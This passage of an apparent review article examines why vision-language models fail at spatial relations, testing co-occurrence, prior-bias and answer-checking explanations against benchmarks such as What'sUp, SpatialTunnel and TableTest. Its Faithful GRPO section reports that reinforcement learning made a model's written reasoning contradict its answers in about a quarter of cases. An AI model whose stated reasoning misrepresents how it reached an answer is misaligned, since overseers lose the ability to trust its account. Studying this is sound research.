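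Kamath and colleagues tested the claim about the objective more strictly. They took the four million LAION-2B captions with spatial prepositions and paired each with a false caption that used the opposite preposition, so CLIP had to tell "above" from "below" to do well. It could not even fit its training data. The loss stayed about 500 times as high as without the false captions, whether they trained on half the data or all of it, and also when they used larger encoders. The lack of reward for spatial accuracy is therefore not the only obstacle. Ambiguous captions may be another, because no encoder can learn which preposition is right if the picture doesn't show it. CLIP may also be badly suited to representing these relations.

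The bag-of-words description needs a further qualification. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) examines whether CLIP encodes which attribute belongs to which object, such as which of two objects is red. Simple classifiers could recover this from the image vector alone and from the text vector alone, but it was lost in the comparison between the two. A model can therefore fail a matching test even when its vectors contain the relevant information. The finding concerns attributes, and positions may behave differently. LLaVA uses CLIP's image features but not its matching step, so it may have access to more information than CLIP's own answers suggest.

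### What next-token prediction rewards

A model that predicts a caption word by word has to use word order, since "a cup on a" and "a on cup a" have different likely continuations. But this training may still give it little incentive to use the image when predicting a preposition.

Suppose that whenever a caption mentions a cup and a table, the next word is either "on" or "under", and "on" is right 95% of the time. A model that ignores the image does best by giving "on" a probability of 95%. Its average loss on that word is

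$$-0.95\ln 0.95 - 0.05\ln 0.05 \approx 0.20 \text{ nats}$$

A model that reads the image perfectly has zero loss on that word, so reading the image reduces the loss by at most 0.20 nats. If "on" and "under" were equally common, it could reduce the loss by up to 0.69 nats.

| How often "on" is right | Most that reading the image can save |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 nats |
| 80% | 0.50 nats |
| 95% | 0.20 nats |
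| 99% | 0.06 nats |

The general form of this quantity is the conditional mutual information between the next word and the image, which *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) uses to measure how much a token depends on vision:

$$I(\text{word}; \text{image} \mid \text{text}) = H(\text{word} \mid \text{text}) - H(\text{word} \mid \text{text}, \text{image})$$

Here $H$ is the average uncertainty, in nats, that remains about the word. An image can remove only the uncertainty that the preceding text leaves. If a caption begins "a photo of a" and a thousand nouns are equally likely to follow, seeing the object removes up to 6.9 nats, about 35 times the 0.20 nats removed by seeing the cup's position. Spatial prepositions are also rare. If one caption in 450 contains one, as in LAION-2B, removing 0.20 nats from each averages about 0.0004 nats per caption.

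The model that ignores images has a loss of only 0.05 nats when the cup is on the table, but 3.0 nats on the one picture in twenty where the cup is underneath. Most of its average loss therefore comes from the unusual pictures, which give a strong training signal to use the image when they appear. The objective never rewards ignoring the image, because a model that reads every picture correctly always has the lowest loss. Next-token prediction favors co-occurrence only in that learning it reduces the loss more, and sooner, than learning geometry does.

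Measurements on real training data are consistent with this account. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) compares the loss on each token of LLaVA-1.5's fine-tuning data with and without the image. The image made a large difference for some tokens and none for others. It helped more with words for visible things than with function words, a class that normally includes "on" and "under".

The order in which models learn is also consistent with pretraining rewarding co-occurrence more than geometry. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) follows models without a vision encoder through training and splits what they gain from an image into global information and layout information. On captions and charts, the gain from global information was present from the start, while the gain from layout grew with training. A model that stops learning early would therefore be weaker on layout.

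The same experiments show that models may not learn to use an image even when doing so would lower their loss. After 40 billion tokens of training, the image accounted for only 3% of the encoder-free models' loss on screenshots, compared with 52% for models with a pretrained encoder. The encoder-free models had therefore not learned to extract information in the screenshots that would have lowered their loss. On images of text, their loss fell by 0.83 nats between one billion and 40 billion tokens, but replacing the image with a uniform one never raised it by more than 0.11 nats, so almost all the improvement came from predicting language better.

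Images contribute more as training computation increases. *More Than Seeing* trained matched pairs of models on the same text, one with real images and the other with meaningless padding in their place. Padding raised the loss on text that accompanied images by about 3% in the smallest training runs compared and about 8% in the largest. The difference grew roughly as the fourth root of computation, so ten times as much computation made it about 1.8 times as large. This counts against the idea that models stop learning from images once they have learned which things tend to appear together.

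The comparison removes the whole image, so it is unclear how much of that growing contribution concerns spatial arrangement. The researchers also gave the largest models text-only spatial problems. Training on real images raised scores by about 3 points on average for locating objects and navigating, and by 5 points for planning how to stack blocks. The benefit was inconsistent on questions about spatial relations themselves.

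### What co-occurrence does to accuracy

The rewards described so far suggest that models should depend on which things appear together. Qu and Xie, whose account of CLIP's loss appears above, measured this dependence directly. They used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words appear in the same caption with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\text{PMI}(c_1, c_2) = \log \frac{p(c_1, c_2)}{p(c_1)\,p(c_2)}$$

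If "cup" appears in 1% of captions and "table" in 2%, they would appear together in 0.02% by chance. If they appear together in 0.2%, the ratio is 10 and the PMI, its natural logarithm, is 2.3. Dividing by the frequency of each word matters because rare pairs often consist of rare words, and CLIP is known to recognize rare things less well. Qu and Xie calculated PMI for pairs drawn from 21,718 words in the captions of LAION-400M, a smaller relative of LAION-2B.

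They then chose 200,000 pairs of an object category and another concept, ranging from familiar to very unusual. A language model wrote a caption for each pair, an image generator drew it, and they tested whether CLIP could name the object category. Its accuracy rose with the pair's PMI, with a correlation of r = 0.97 (1 would be a perfect straight line). It was 14 percentage points more accurate on the 5% of images with the highest PMI than on the 5% with the lowest. CLIP found the same kind of object, such as a broom, harder to recognize when it was paired with an unusual concept. Using the largest of four CLIP models reduced the gap only from 14.8 to 13.4 points.

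CLIP gets each image either right or wrong, so a correlation of 0.97 can only describe averages over many images and does not mean that PMI predicts individual mistakes. Another concern is that the image generator may draw unusual combinations badly.

Qu and Xie's test with real photographs reduces that concern. They pasted a picture of another object at a random place in each photograph, at no more than a tenth of the photograph's size. CLIP again did worse when the added object rarely appeared with the main one, though the correlation was weaker (r = 0.75). The gap was 10 points. Every photograph had an object pasted into it, so the oddness of pasting alone cannot explain the gap.

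Fine-tuning CLIP on photographs edited in this way cut the gap from 10 points to 1 on new edited photographs. But compared with fine-tuning on unedited photographs, it barely changed the relationship between PMI and accuracy on the generated images. CLIP apparently learned to handle pasted objects without becoming less dependent on familiar combinations in general.

The effect carries over to models built on CLIP. Qu and Xie built a version of LLaVA-1.5 with an encoder trained on LAION-400M, and calculated the average PMI of the words in each question and its correct answer. On open-ended questions about photographs, accuracy was 15 points higher for the most familiar word combinations than for the least familiar (r = 0.62). The gap was also 15 points on questions about text in images (r = 0.70). The standard LLaVA-1.5, whose encoder was trained on OpenAI's private data, had gaps of 13 and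 10 points. Questions with unusual words may also be harder for other reasons, so these gaps may not be due to PMI alone.

LLaVA also answered "yes" more often when the words in a question had a high PMI (r = 0.77). Qu and Xie interpret this as a bias toward answering "yes" when things usually go together, whatever the image contains. However, they calculated the correlation from questions whose correct answer was "yes", so better recognition of familiar combinations would produce the same result. A higher rate of wrong "yes" answers to high-PMI questions whose correct answer is "no" would be stronger evidence of bias.

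These results are about which objects appear together, not where they are. A picture of a cup under a table has the same PMI as one of a cup on a table, because the pairs have no order and Qu and Xie removed stopwords before counting. Stopwords are very common words, normally including "on" and "under". In the pasted-object test, the object's position was random.

Qu and Xie found that familiar pairs of objects made models more accurate. But the explanation of spatial errors implies that models should go wrong on familiar pairs, such as cups and tables, because they have learned a strong association between those objects and their usual arrangement. Both effects are possible, since associating cups with tables could help a model recognize a cup but also bias its answer about where the cup is. Showing the second effect would require separate evidence based on how often each arrangement occurs.

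### Grounding that outgrows co-occurrence

Even if co-occurrence dominates early training, it need not remain the basis of what a model knows. Wu and colleagues measured grounding by how much a matching object makes a word easier to predict, and they tracked this measure throughout training. For each of 100 common nouns, they counted the 512-token stretches of training data that contained both the token for the object in the scene and the token for the spoken word. They then calculated how much of the variation in grounding between nouns this count explained.

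In transformers, the share of variation explained by co-occurrence rose sharply at first and then fell, while grounding kept improving. In the LSTM, an older kind of network, co-occurrence explained more and more of the variation, but grounding improved little. Learning which words and objects go together was evidently not enough to make the LSTM use the object present in its input.

The transformer result held, though a little less clearly, when Wu and colleagues replaced the written scene descriptions with photographs. They created mismatches by using an image generator to replace the object in the photograph, so the model had to respond to a change in the picture. Training on next-token prediction alone can therefore produce answers that depend on what is visible, which is evidence against the claim that this objective teaches only co-occurrence.

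The falling correlation is weaker evidence than it may seem, because it could fall even if the model learned every noun from co-occurrence. Differences in frequency may matter less once the model has seen even the less common nouns many times. The models were also small, and the experiment tested nouns. Captions are most useful for learning whether an object is present, so the experiment doesn't show whether "under" would follow the same pattern as "book".

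### How far the data have changed

The figures for LAION-2B describe how web pages label images. Many newer training sets contain text that someone wrote, or had a model write, specifically to describe the image. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Beyond*, compared four collections:

| Collection | Number of examples | Captions with a common spatial preposition |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | 5.9 billion (as they list it) | 0.22% |
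| CC-3M | 3.3 million | 0.51% |
| SBU Captions | 1 million | 1.44% |
| ShareGPT4V-PT | 1.2 million | 64.71% |

ShareGPT4V-PT's captions are detailed, and a longer caption has more chances to include a preposition, so the last figure overstates the difference in how closely each text describes a spatial arrangement. It still shows that the scarcity of spatial language comes from using ordinary web captions, and that developers can avoid it.

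But detailed captions can be wrong, particularly when a model writes them. Kamath and colleagues checked samples of LLaVA-1.5's training data, much of which GPT-4 had written, and found descriptions that used "left of" where "right of" was correct. They estimate that 4.7% of the examples correctly use one of their four spatial expressions. For COCO, whose human caption writers weren't asked to describe positions, the figure is 3.7%.

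Some training data give locations as coordinates instead of prepositions, so a search for spatial words misses them. The data for Molmo, an open model from 2024, include such coordinates. The preceding text predicts a coordinate much less well than it predicts the choice between "on" and "under", so the same next-token objective gives a large reward for finding the object in the image. Qwen3-VL's training on 3D spatial reasoning, and spatial fine-tuning more generally, change the reward in a similar way.

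Models with broader or undisclosed training data have also done far better on simple relations than would be expected from the LAION-2B figures. Qwen2-VL, from 2024, chose the right preposition for 98% of the household photographs in Kamath and colleagues' 2026 test. Its full training data are not public, so nobody outside Alibaba can tell how much of this came from spatial text, coordinates or scale. The result does show that next-token training can teach these relations, so the rarity of prepositions in web captions is not enough to explain a newer model's spatial mistakes.

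## Whether models give the usual answer when the picture shows an unusual one

The second premise of the popular explanation is that a model shown a picture of a cup under a table should tend to answer "on", because cups are usually on tables. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) similarly suggests that a model may have learned from language alone that, given a man and a chair, the man is most likely on the chair.

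If models give the usual answer when the picture shows an unusual one, their wrong answers should tend to describe the usual arrangement, and they should do much better when the objects have no usual arrangement. Low scores on unusual pictures don't establish this, since a model with poor spatial vision would get them wrong too.

### Photographs that change only the arrangement

Kamath and colleagues built What'sUp in 2023 so that expectations about objects couldn't raise a model's score. It has 820 photographs of household objects, in 205 sets of four. In about half of the photographs, an object is on, under, left of or right of a table, chair or armchair. In the rest, two objects of similar size stand on a black tabletop, with one in front of, behind, left of or right of the other, and neither has a usual place. A tripod kept the view nearly constant within each set. Because people mostly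 photograph dogs under tables, the researchers put a dog on a table.

On What'sUp, the model has to choose among four captions that differ only in the preposition. The four relations in each half of the benchmark are equally common, so a model that ignores the pictures scores 25%. Of the 18 models in the study, a version of BLIP fine-tuned to answer questions about photographs did best on the benchmark.

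| | What'sUp | COCO-spatial | GQA-spatial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 41.7% |
| CLIP (larger version) | 26.1% | 49.5% | 47.3% | 41.0% |
| Fine-tuned BLIP | 47.8% | 62.0% | 58.4% | 56.0% |
| People | 100% | 97.3% | 99.0% | 98.8% |

The study's main figures, 56% for BLIP and 99% for people, are averages over three tests. Two of these, COCO-spatial and GQA-spatial, use ordinary photographs with two captions each.

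Kamath and colleagues also scored What'sUp in two stricter ways. One counted a pair of opposite relations, such as a mug on and under a table, only if the model got both right. The other counted a set of four only if the model got all four right. Guessing would get one pair in 16 and one set in 256 right. All the models did very poorly on both measures.

The models of 2023 could barely tell the arrangements apart, but this is weak evidence that they were completing patterns. Some gave the same one or two prepositions for every picture, whatever objects it showed. A model relying on expectations about objects would have varied its answers, putting mugs on tables and dogs under them. Other models made errors with no apparent pattern.

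BLIP's scores also suggest that expectations are not its main problem. It got 30% of the way from chance to a perfect score on What'sUp, 24% on COCO-spatial and 17% on GQA-spatial. If they were the main problem, it should have done worst on What'sUp, because Kamath and colleagues designed those photographs to defeat expectations. The comparison is rough, because the ordinary photographs in the other two sets are more cluttered. The researchers also adjusted the models' scores for how probable each caption is without an image. This should help if expectations about captions cause the errors, but it made no dramatic difference.

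The models recognized the objects easily. When objects in some of the photographs were recolored and the four captions differed only in color, four CLIP-type models always chose correctly, but they averaged 31% on the prepositions.

Many newer models no longer have this difficulty. In Kamath and colleagues' 2026 test, Qwen2-VL scored 98% on household photographs, far above any of the 2023 results. With only 2% of images wrong, it must have got at least 96% of the contrast pairs fully correct, so its answers must depend on how the objects are arranged. *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026) reports about 93% for GPT-6 Astra and 92% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions about relative position. However, those questions are about ordinary scenes, so the models could have answered some of them correctly from expectation.

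Models that match images to captions, as CLIP does, still lag behind. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026) reports that six such models scored between 22% and 27% on What'sUp. Some of them were trained with each image and its mirror image in the same batch, with "left" and "right" swapped in the mirror image's caption, but these did no better than the others.

### Familiar things with one detail changed

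Evidence that models favor the familiar answer is much clearer for counting. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) altered pictures of well-known things, for example by giving a puma a fifth leg or an Adidas logo a fourth stripe. They asked five models from 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Every model recognized the subject and counted correctly on a sample of unaltered pictures, but on the test pictures the models were right 17% of the time on average.

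| What the pictures show | Right answers | Familiar answers |
|---|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg | 2% | 94% |
| Altered car and shoe logos | 6% | 93% |
| Flags with a star or stripe added or removed | 9% | 89% |
| Chess sets with a piece removed or replaced | 26% | 68% |
| Game boards with a row or column added or removed | 2% | 93% |
| Patterned grids with one odd cell | 22% | 43% |

The seventh domain is optical illusions, some of them altered so that the well-known answer is wrong. The models were right about half the time on the altered ones, no better than guessing between "yes" and "no". In the grids, which Vo and colleagues invented, the "familiar" answer is whatever fits the surrounding cells. So a model can follow a pattern it first saw in the picture itself.

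Across all seven domains, 76% of answers were the familiar one and another 7% were wrong in some other way, so the familiar answer accounts for about 91% of the errors. Any error on a yes/no question about an illusion automatically matches the familiar answer, but the share is still about 90% without the illusions.

Poor vision could explain part of this pattern. A model that overlooks the puma's fifth leg will count four, the familiar answer. The chess sets are a better test, because a model that misses one of the 31 pieces should answer 30. To answer 32, it has to count a piece that isn't there. The models still gave the familiar answer 68% of the time in that domain.

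Vo and colleagues also trained a probe on the output of vision encoders, and it recovered the number of legs with 95% accuracy. An encoder's output can therefore include the extra leg, though this may not be true of the encoders in the five models, which are closed. People also found some of the pictures hard, scoring between about 45% and 96% under time limits.

The researchers next removed the backgrounds. In photographs, they kept only the part to be counted, and in drawn pictures, they removed or changed whatever made the subject recognizable. Accuracy rose by 21 points.

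| | Right | Familiar answer | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| With background | 17% | 76% | 7% |
| Without background | 38% | 35% | 27% |

Removing the background also simplifies the picture, so some of the gain may come from better vision. But better vision alone should not make other errors almost four times as common. More likely, the models had been answering by recognizing the subject, and when they could no longer recognize it, they had to count, which they do badly.

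Familiar answers also became less common as the models reasoned for longer. For Grok 4, o3 and o4-mini, accuracy rose with the length of the reasoning to about 40% at best and then fell. Beyond that point, the models still made fewer familiar errors but made more errors of other kinds. However, the models chose how long to reason, so long reasoning may simply be a sign of a difficult picture. On 36% of the questions, o3 used no reasoning tokens. Asking the models to double-check, or to rely only on the image, made little difference.

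This is strong evidence that models released in 2025 gave familiar answers when the pictures contradicted those answers, but it doesn't show that they do so for spatial relations. The questions are about how many parts something has or whether it is the standard version, and only the grid questions require finding a particular location. A model may be strongly biased toward answering that a puma has four legs, but much less biased toward a particular answer about where a cup is.

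### Taking the picture away

Researchers can also test whether models depend on a picture by removing it. *Is A Picture Worth A Thousand Words?* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2024) introduced SpatialEval, a benchmark of maps, mazes, grids and photographs. In one task, models see a five-by-five grid with an animal in each cell and must answer questions such as which animal is in the top left corner. The researchers gave models both the picture and text listing the contents of every cell. They then removed the picture or replaced it with random noise or a picture from another question.

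Many models did better without the picture. LLaVA-1.6-34B, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, scored 39% on the grids with the picture and 59% without it. Some models also did better with noise than with the right picture. Wang, Ming and colleagues conclude that models rely less on images when text supplies the answer.

That failure differs from giving the usual arrangement. The text described the scene completely, so a model could answer correctly from the text alone, without any expectations about the scene. The grids also have no usual arrangement, since there is no reason to expect a giraffe in one row rather than another.

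The models did use the pictures. One version of LLaVA-1.6 scored 73% on the grids with text alone, 59% with the right picture added, and 42% with a picture of a different grid. If it had ignored the picture, swapping it would have had no effect. It apparently combined the picture with the text, even when the two conflicted and the text was enough to answer the question.

### Height in the picture as a stand-in for distance

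Some misleading expectations have nothing to do with what the objects are. In a photograph of a level floor, things that are farther away appear higher up. If a level camera with focal length $f$ is at height $H$ above the floor, a point on the floor at distance $Z$ appears below the horizon by

$$v = \frac{fH}{Z}$$

If a camera is 1.5 meters above the floor and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a cup on the floor 2 meters away appears 750 pixels below the horizon, and a cup 6 meters away appears 250 pixels below it. A model could therefore answer most questions about which object is farther away by picking the one higher in the image.

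Min, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Why Far Looks Up*, tested whether models assume that the object higher in the picture is farther away. They first sorted the depth questions in two existing benchmarks by whether the farther object was also the higher one. In EmbSpatial-Bench, which uses indoor scenes, the farther object was higher in 976 questions and lower in 129, so picking the higher object gives the right answer 88% of the time when the heights clearly differ. Every model did worse when the farther object was lower. The accuracy of Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open model, fell from 73% to 42%.

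Indoor scenes in which the farther object is lower may be difficult for other reasons, such as objects hiding one another. Min and colleagues therefore built SpatialTunnel, a set of computer-generated pictures of a square corridor containing two objects, each a cube or a sphere. Each object stays at a fixed distance but moves through 16 positions around the floor, walls and ceiling. The farther object is sometimes higher and sometimes lower, but the right answer never changes. Each picture has four yes/no questions, two with the answer "yes" and two with "no", so a general tendency to answer "yes", like the one Qu and Xie suspected in LLaVA, cannot raise the score.

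| Model | Right when the farther object is higher | Right when it is lower |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 65.3% | 34.2% |
| Molmo-7B | 71.8% | 43.4% |
| GPT-5.2, default setting | 67.3% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 98.0% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 95.8% | 90.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.5% | 93.3% |

A model that couldn't judge depth at all would get 50% in both columns. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's 34.2% is well below that, so something in the pictures, probably height, is leading it to wrong answers. The larger models use height much less, if at all, and Gemini 2.5 Pro does slightly better when height points to the wrong answer.

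For Qwen3-VL-235B, the gap is 5 points in the corridor but 32 points in EmbSpatial-Bench. The model may rely on height more in realistic scenes, but much of the larger gap probably comes from other differences between the two groups of scenes.

Apparent size can mislead models in a similar way. Min and colleagues kept the distances fixed while enlarging the farther object and shrinking the nearer one. They had fine-tuned one version of Molmo on two million spatial examples, and the average probability it assigned to the right answer fell from 89% to 64% as the farther object became the larger one. For the original Molmo, the probability fell only from 61% to 55%. The extra training made the model much better at judging depth overall, but also more dependent on size.

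In both cases the model has learned a regularity about how scenes look in photographs. Cubes and spheres have no usual place in a corridor, so statistics about which objects occur together can't produce these errors. The model does use the picture, since its answer changes when an object moves up or down, but it fails at grounded checking because it responds to height when the question is about distance. This fits the general idea that models rely on what is usual, but contradicts the more specific claim that they learn co-occurrence instead of layout.

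### Everyday objects in unusual layouts

*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of the cup-and-table prediction. Its spatial task has 240 pictures based on What'sUp, COCO-spatial and GQA-spatial. An image generator recreated 160 scenes with common layouts and edited 80 into layouts unusual for their objects. The model chooses among left, right, front, behind, top and bottom. Two people labeled each picture without knowing the intended answer, and the researchers kept it only if both chose that answer and approved the picture's quality.

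Qwen3-VL 32B scored 42 points lower on the unusual layouts than on the common ones. It scored 80.8% on plain colored shapes with the same six possible answers, so it can evidently judge simple layouts. Its expectations about the objects probably interfere with its judgment of unusual layouts.

However, none of the original photographs selected had "top" or "bottom" as the correct answer, so those answers were correct only in edited pictures. The two groups of pictures therefore differ in their correct answers as well as in how surprising their layouts are. The control with shapes doesn't rule out the possibility that a weakness with those two words accounts for much of the gap. If the six answers were equally common there, a model could score 80.8% while getting all of the other four right and only 42% of "top" and "bottom". Measuring accuracy on "top" and "bottom" alone, for both shapes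 and real objects, would show whether this weakness explains the gap.

A related task, identifying the direction an object faces, gives better evidence that expectations influence the answers. Wang, Wu and colleagues replaced each image with a short description of its subject, such as "A girl carrying an umbrella". Random guessing among the six directions would be right 17% of the time. Qwen3-VL 32B was right 42% of the time when the missing picture showed a common direction and 3% when it showed an unusual one, so it evidently favors certain directions even without a picture. With the pictures restored, its accuracy was still 47 percentage points lower on the unusual directions. However, the unusual directions were all "up" and "down", so the same problem with particular words applies.

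The researchers then tried in-context learning, putting example pictures with their correct answers in the prompt without changing the model. A few examples are unlikely to give a model a visual ability it lacks, so if they correct its answers, it could probably already judge the pictures.

| Change in accuracy with 16 examples | Common layouts | Unusual layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | −0.2 points | +5.2 points |
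| Qwen3-VL 235B | +2.9 points | +12.3 points |

The examples helped mostly where expectations are wrong, as the premise implies. But for the 32B model, they closed only about 5 points of the 42-point gap on spatial relations. Averaged over all five tasks, which also include leg counting, colors and the shapes of traffic signs, they raised accuracy on unusual pictures by 15 points for the 32B model and 27 for the 235B model. Spatial relations improved least in both models. A default expectation that examples can easily override therefore explains less of the spatial errors than of the others.

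Vo and colleagues found that showing models examples of altered animals didn't help with counting legs. Wang, Wu and colleagues attribute this to too few examples and too little variety in the answers. Their own examples had a balanced mix of answers and, where possible, equal numbers of common and unusual pictures. A model may also learn from such a mix that unusual answers are likely in this test. It would then make sense for the model to rely less on the usual answer, even if it perceived the pictures no better than before.

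### Whether unusual pictures are simply harder to see

Unusual pictures may be harder to interpret, such as one of a cup in the dark space under a table, and an image generator may draw a strange scene badly. An object can also be harder to recognize when it appears with something unusual. *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared photographs of the same kind of object in typical and atypical pairings, such as a skateboard with a person and a skateboard with a cat. Five kinds of vision model, including one vision-language model, scored 5 to 11 points lower on the atypical pairings. A similar gap appeared in computer-generated scenes, and blinded studies with people ruled out poor rendering as the cause.

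A model asked where a spoon is relative to a dog may therefore fail because it never recognized the spoon. This is less of a concern in What'sUp, where every picture in a set shows the same mug and table, so the pairing is equally typical whether the mug is on the table or under it.

Two controls help separate errors caused by a difficult image from errors caused by expectation. One is to put unfamiliar or neutral objects in the same layout, and the other is to check whether errors favor the usual answer. If a model can find a featureless block under the table but not a cup, the darkness under the table doesn't explain the error.

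| Test | Neutral objects in the same layout | Direction of errors |
|---|---|---|
| What'sUp | Partly: half the photographs have no usual arrangement, but with different relations | Described only in general terms |
| Vo and colleagues | No | Yes: about 91% match the familiar answer |
| SpatialTunnel | Yes: all the objects are neutral | Yes: some models score below chance when height misleads |
| Wang, Wu and colleagues, spatial task | Partly: plain shapes, but not in the same scenes | No |

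Wang, Wu and colleagues couldn't measure whether spatial errors favor the expected answer because they didn't define one expected answer for each pair of objects. If a cup is under a table, their score treats the wrong answers "left" and "top" the same, although only "top" matches the usual arrangement. They could find the expected answer by asking the model each question without the picture, as Ma and colleagues do for their prior adherence rate.

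A model that correctly weighs poor evidence will also err toward the usual answer, so the direction of errors alone can still mislead. Testing neutral objects in the same positions would show whether poor visibility is the cause, because it would affect them too. None of the four tests combines both controls for everyday objects and relations such as "on" and "under".

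## Whether models check their answers against the scene

The third premise of the popular explanation is that models do not check a candidate answer against the picture. A model that did should give consistent answers to questions that mean the same thing, write reasoning that matches what is visible, and keep a correct answer when the picture has not changed.

If a model fails one of these tests, something other than the scene has influenced its answers. Passing is weaker evidence that the model checked the scene, because wrong answers can also be consistent. For example, a model that always assumes cups are on tables will say that the cup is on the table and that the table is under the cup, even when the cup is on the floor.

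### Questions that mean the same thing

What'sUp keeps the question fixed and changes the arrangement. *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition* (Khemlani, Tran and colleagues, 2025) does the reverse with a benchmark called TableTest. Its computer-generated pictures show two objects side by side on a table, such as a blender to the right of a cupcake. The researchers chose 64 largely unrelated objects and made 4,032 pictures, one for every ordered pair. They tested three open models, Llama 3.2, Idefics2 and InstructBLIP, each of which could name at least 96% of the objects when shown them alone.

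Each model then answered eight kinds of question about left and right, most in several equivalent versions. As a control, the researchers replaced the picture with two sentences stating which object was on which side.

| Task | Llama 3.2: picture | Llama 3.2: text | Idefics2: picture | Idefics2: text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge a statement true or false | 86% | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| Choose a true statement from four | 86% | 93% | 84% | 95% |
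| Choose a false statement from four | 44% | 85% | 43% | 86% |
| Answer "left or right?" | 98% | 98% | 85% | 100% |
| Fill in both objects in "the … is to the left of the …" | 26% | 96% | 39% | 88% |

Each set of four statements had two true and two false, so random guessing would be right half the time. Both models scored below 50% when they had to find a false statement about a picture.

The order of the answer options also affected accuracy. When the object on the left came first in the question, the three models averaged 89% with the options in the order "left or right" and 66% with the order reversed. When the object on the right came first, they averaged 88% with "right" as the first option and 70% with "left" first. Khemlani and colleagues suspected that the models tended to choose the first relation mentioned. They tested this by adding the irrelevant option "inside of" at the beginning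 or the end, expecting it to lower accuracy more at the beginning. Accuracy was 74% with it first and 71% with it last, so the order effect remains unexplained.

InstructBLIP had the largest drop. When asked to complete a sentence with "left" or "right", it answered correctly 92% of the time if the object on the left came first and 12% of the time if the order was reversed. A model that wrote "left" nearly every time would get the same scores. A blender has no usual position relative to a cupcake, so the model is not completing a familiar arrangement and seems instead to favor the word "left".

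The text control helps test whether such errors come from poor handling of language. Llama 3.2 filled in both objects correctly 96% of the time from text, so it could evidently understand the task. However, the text stated each object's position. A model that has to extract positions from a picture may be less certain of them, so the wording may sway its answer more easily.

Llama 3.2 and the other two are old models, but some newer ones have similar trouble. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) takes questions that Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3 models got wrong and swaps the two objects in each question, which should change the correct answer from "left" to "right", or from "up" to "down". The models repeated their original answer in 64–93% of cases. They often did so after correct answers too. On left–right questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B repeated its answer 66% of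 the time after a wrong answer and 50% of the time after a correct one, so it got the equivalent question wrong for half of the questions it had answered correctly.

Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026), in *Who Is Left of Whom?*, distinguish swapping the objects in the picture from swapping their roles in the question. A model that fails only when the roles are swapped may have located both objects correctly but misidentified which one the question was about.

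Stronger models are more consistent, though not on every kind of question. In *Seeking in Space* (2026), 17 models explored scenes and answered linked questions. When proprietary and larger open models compared two distances, they almost never contradicted their own estimates of those distances. Other paired questions swapped the place where an imagined observer stands with the object the observer faces, which mirrors the correct answer. Proprietary models contradicted themselves on 10–37% of these pairs, compared with 75% by chance. When Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and GPT-6.1 Sol followed an ideal route through the scene, they contradicted themselves less than 2.5% of the time over all linked questions, so better views evidently removed most of the inconsistency.

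### Whether the reasoning fits the picture

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can compare that reasoning with the answer and the image. In *Faithful GRPO*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reason about spatial questions and tested it on about 6,300 questions from seven benchmarks. They used GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that compares each response's score with the average for a group of responses to the same question, in this case five. The score depended only on whether the answer was right and whether the response had the required format.

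During training, the share of cases in which the model's reasoning contradicted its final answer rose from 7.4% to 26.1%, while accuracy rose from 57.7% to 65.1%. The paper's abstract gives the trained model's contradiction rate as 24.5%. In one example, the reasoning supports "lamp", but the model gives the correct answer, "box". A judge model with access to the images rated 72.7% of the visual claims in the reasoning as accurate.

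These contradictions show that the written reasoning is an unreliable record of how the model reached its answer. The model may still have got "box" from the picture and written reasoning that played no part in the answer. Before this training, it scored 64.2% without writing any reasoning, almost as high as the trained model's score.

To improve the reasoning, Kancheti and colleagues required three average scores to reach a minimum:

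- **Consistency:** a judge decides whether the answer follows from the reasoning, and at least 95% of answers must. This judge never receives the image.
- **Accurate claims:** a judge compares each visual claim with the image, and 95% of claims must be accurate.
- **Location:** when the training data mark the relevant regions, the boxes the model draws must overlap them closely enough.

The first two apply only to responses with the right answer. Otherwise the model could meet them by writing coherent, accurate reasoning for wrong answers. Training combines the scores as

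$$A = A_{\text{task}} + \sum_k \lambda_k A_k, \qquad \lambda_k \leftarrow \lambda_k + 0.05\,(\tau_k - c_k)$$

Here $A_{\text{task}}$ is how far a response's ordinary score lies above its group's average, in standard deviations, and $A_k$ is the same measure for the score on constraint $k$. The weight $\lambda_k$ grows while the current average $c_k$ is below the target $\tau_k$ and shrinks while $c_k$ is above it. Weights start at 1 and stay between 0 and 5. If 75% of answers are consistent and the target is 95%, the weight on consistency rises to 1.01 at the next update and keeps rising until the model meets the target.

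| Training | Accuracy | Reasoning contradicts answer | Accurate visual claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers and format only | 65.2% | 26.1% | 72.7% |
| With all three constraints | 67.2% | 1.7% | 86.0% |

The consistency constraint alone cut contradictions to 0.5% and raised accuracy to 66.2%, so half of the two-point gain came without any reward for describing the image accurately. About one visual claim in seven was still wrong, which suggests that making the model consistent was easier than making it describe the image correctly.

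*SpatialChain* (Sousa, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) looked for right answers with bad reasoning. A judge model compared the reasoning of nine models with scene graphs, which are annotated lists of the objects in a photograph and the relations between them. Four of the models answered at least 79% of the questions correctly, but for each of the four, the judge found the reasoning unfaithful to the scene in over 39% of the right answers. The paper calls these answers shortcuts and gives "cup on table" as an example of an association a model might rely on.

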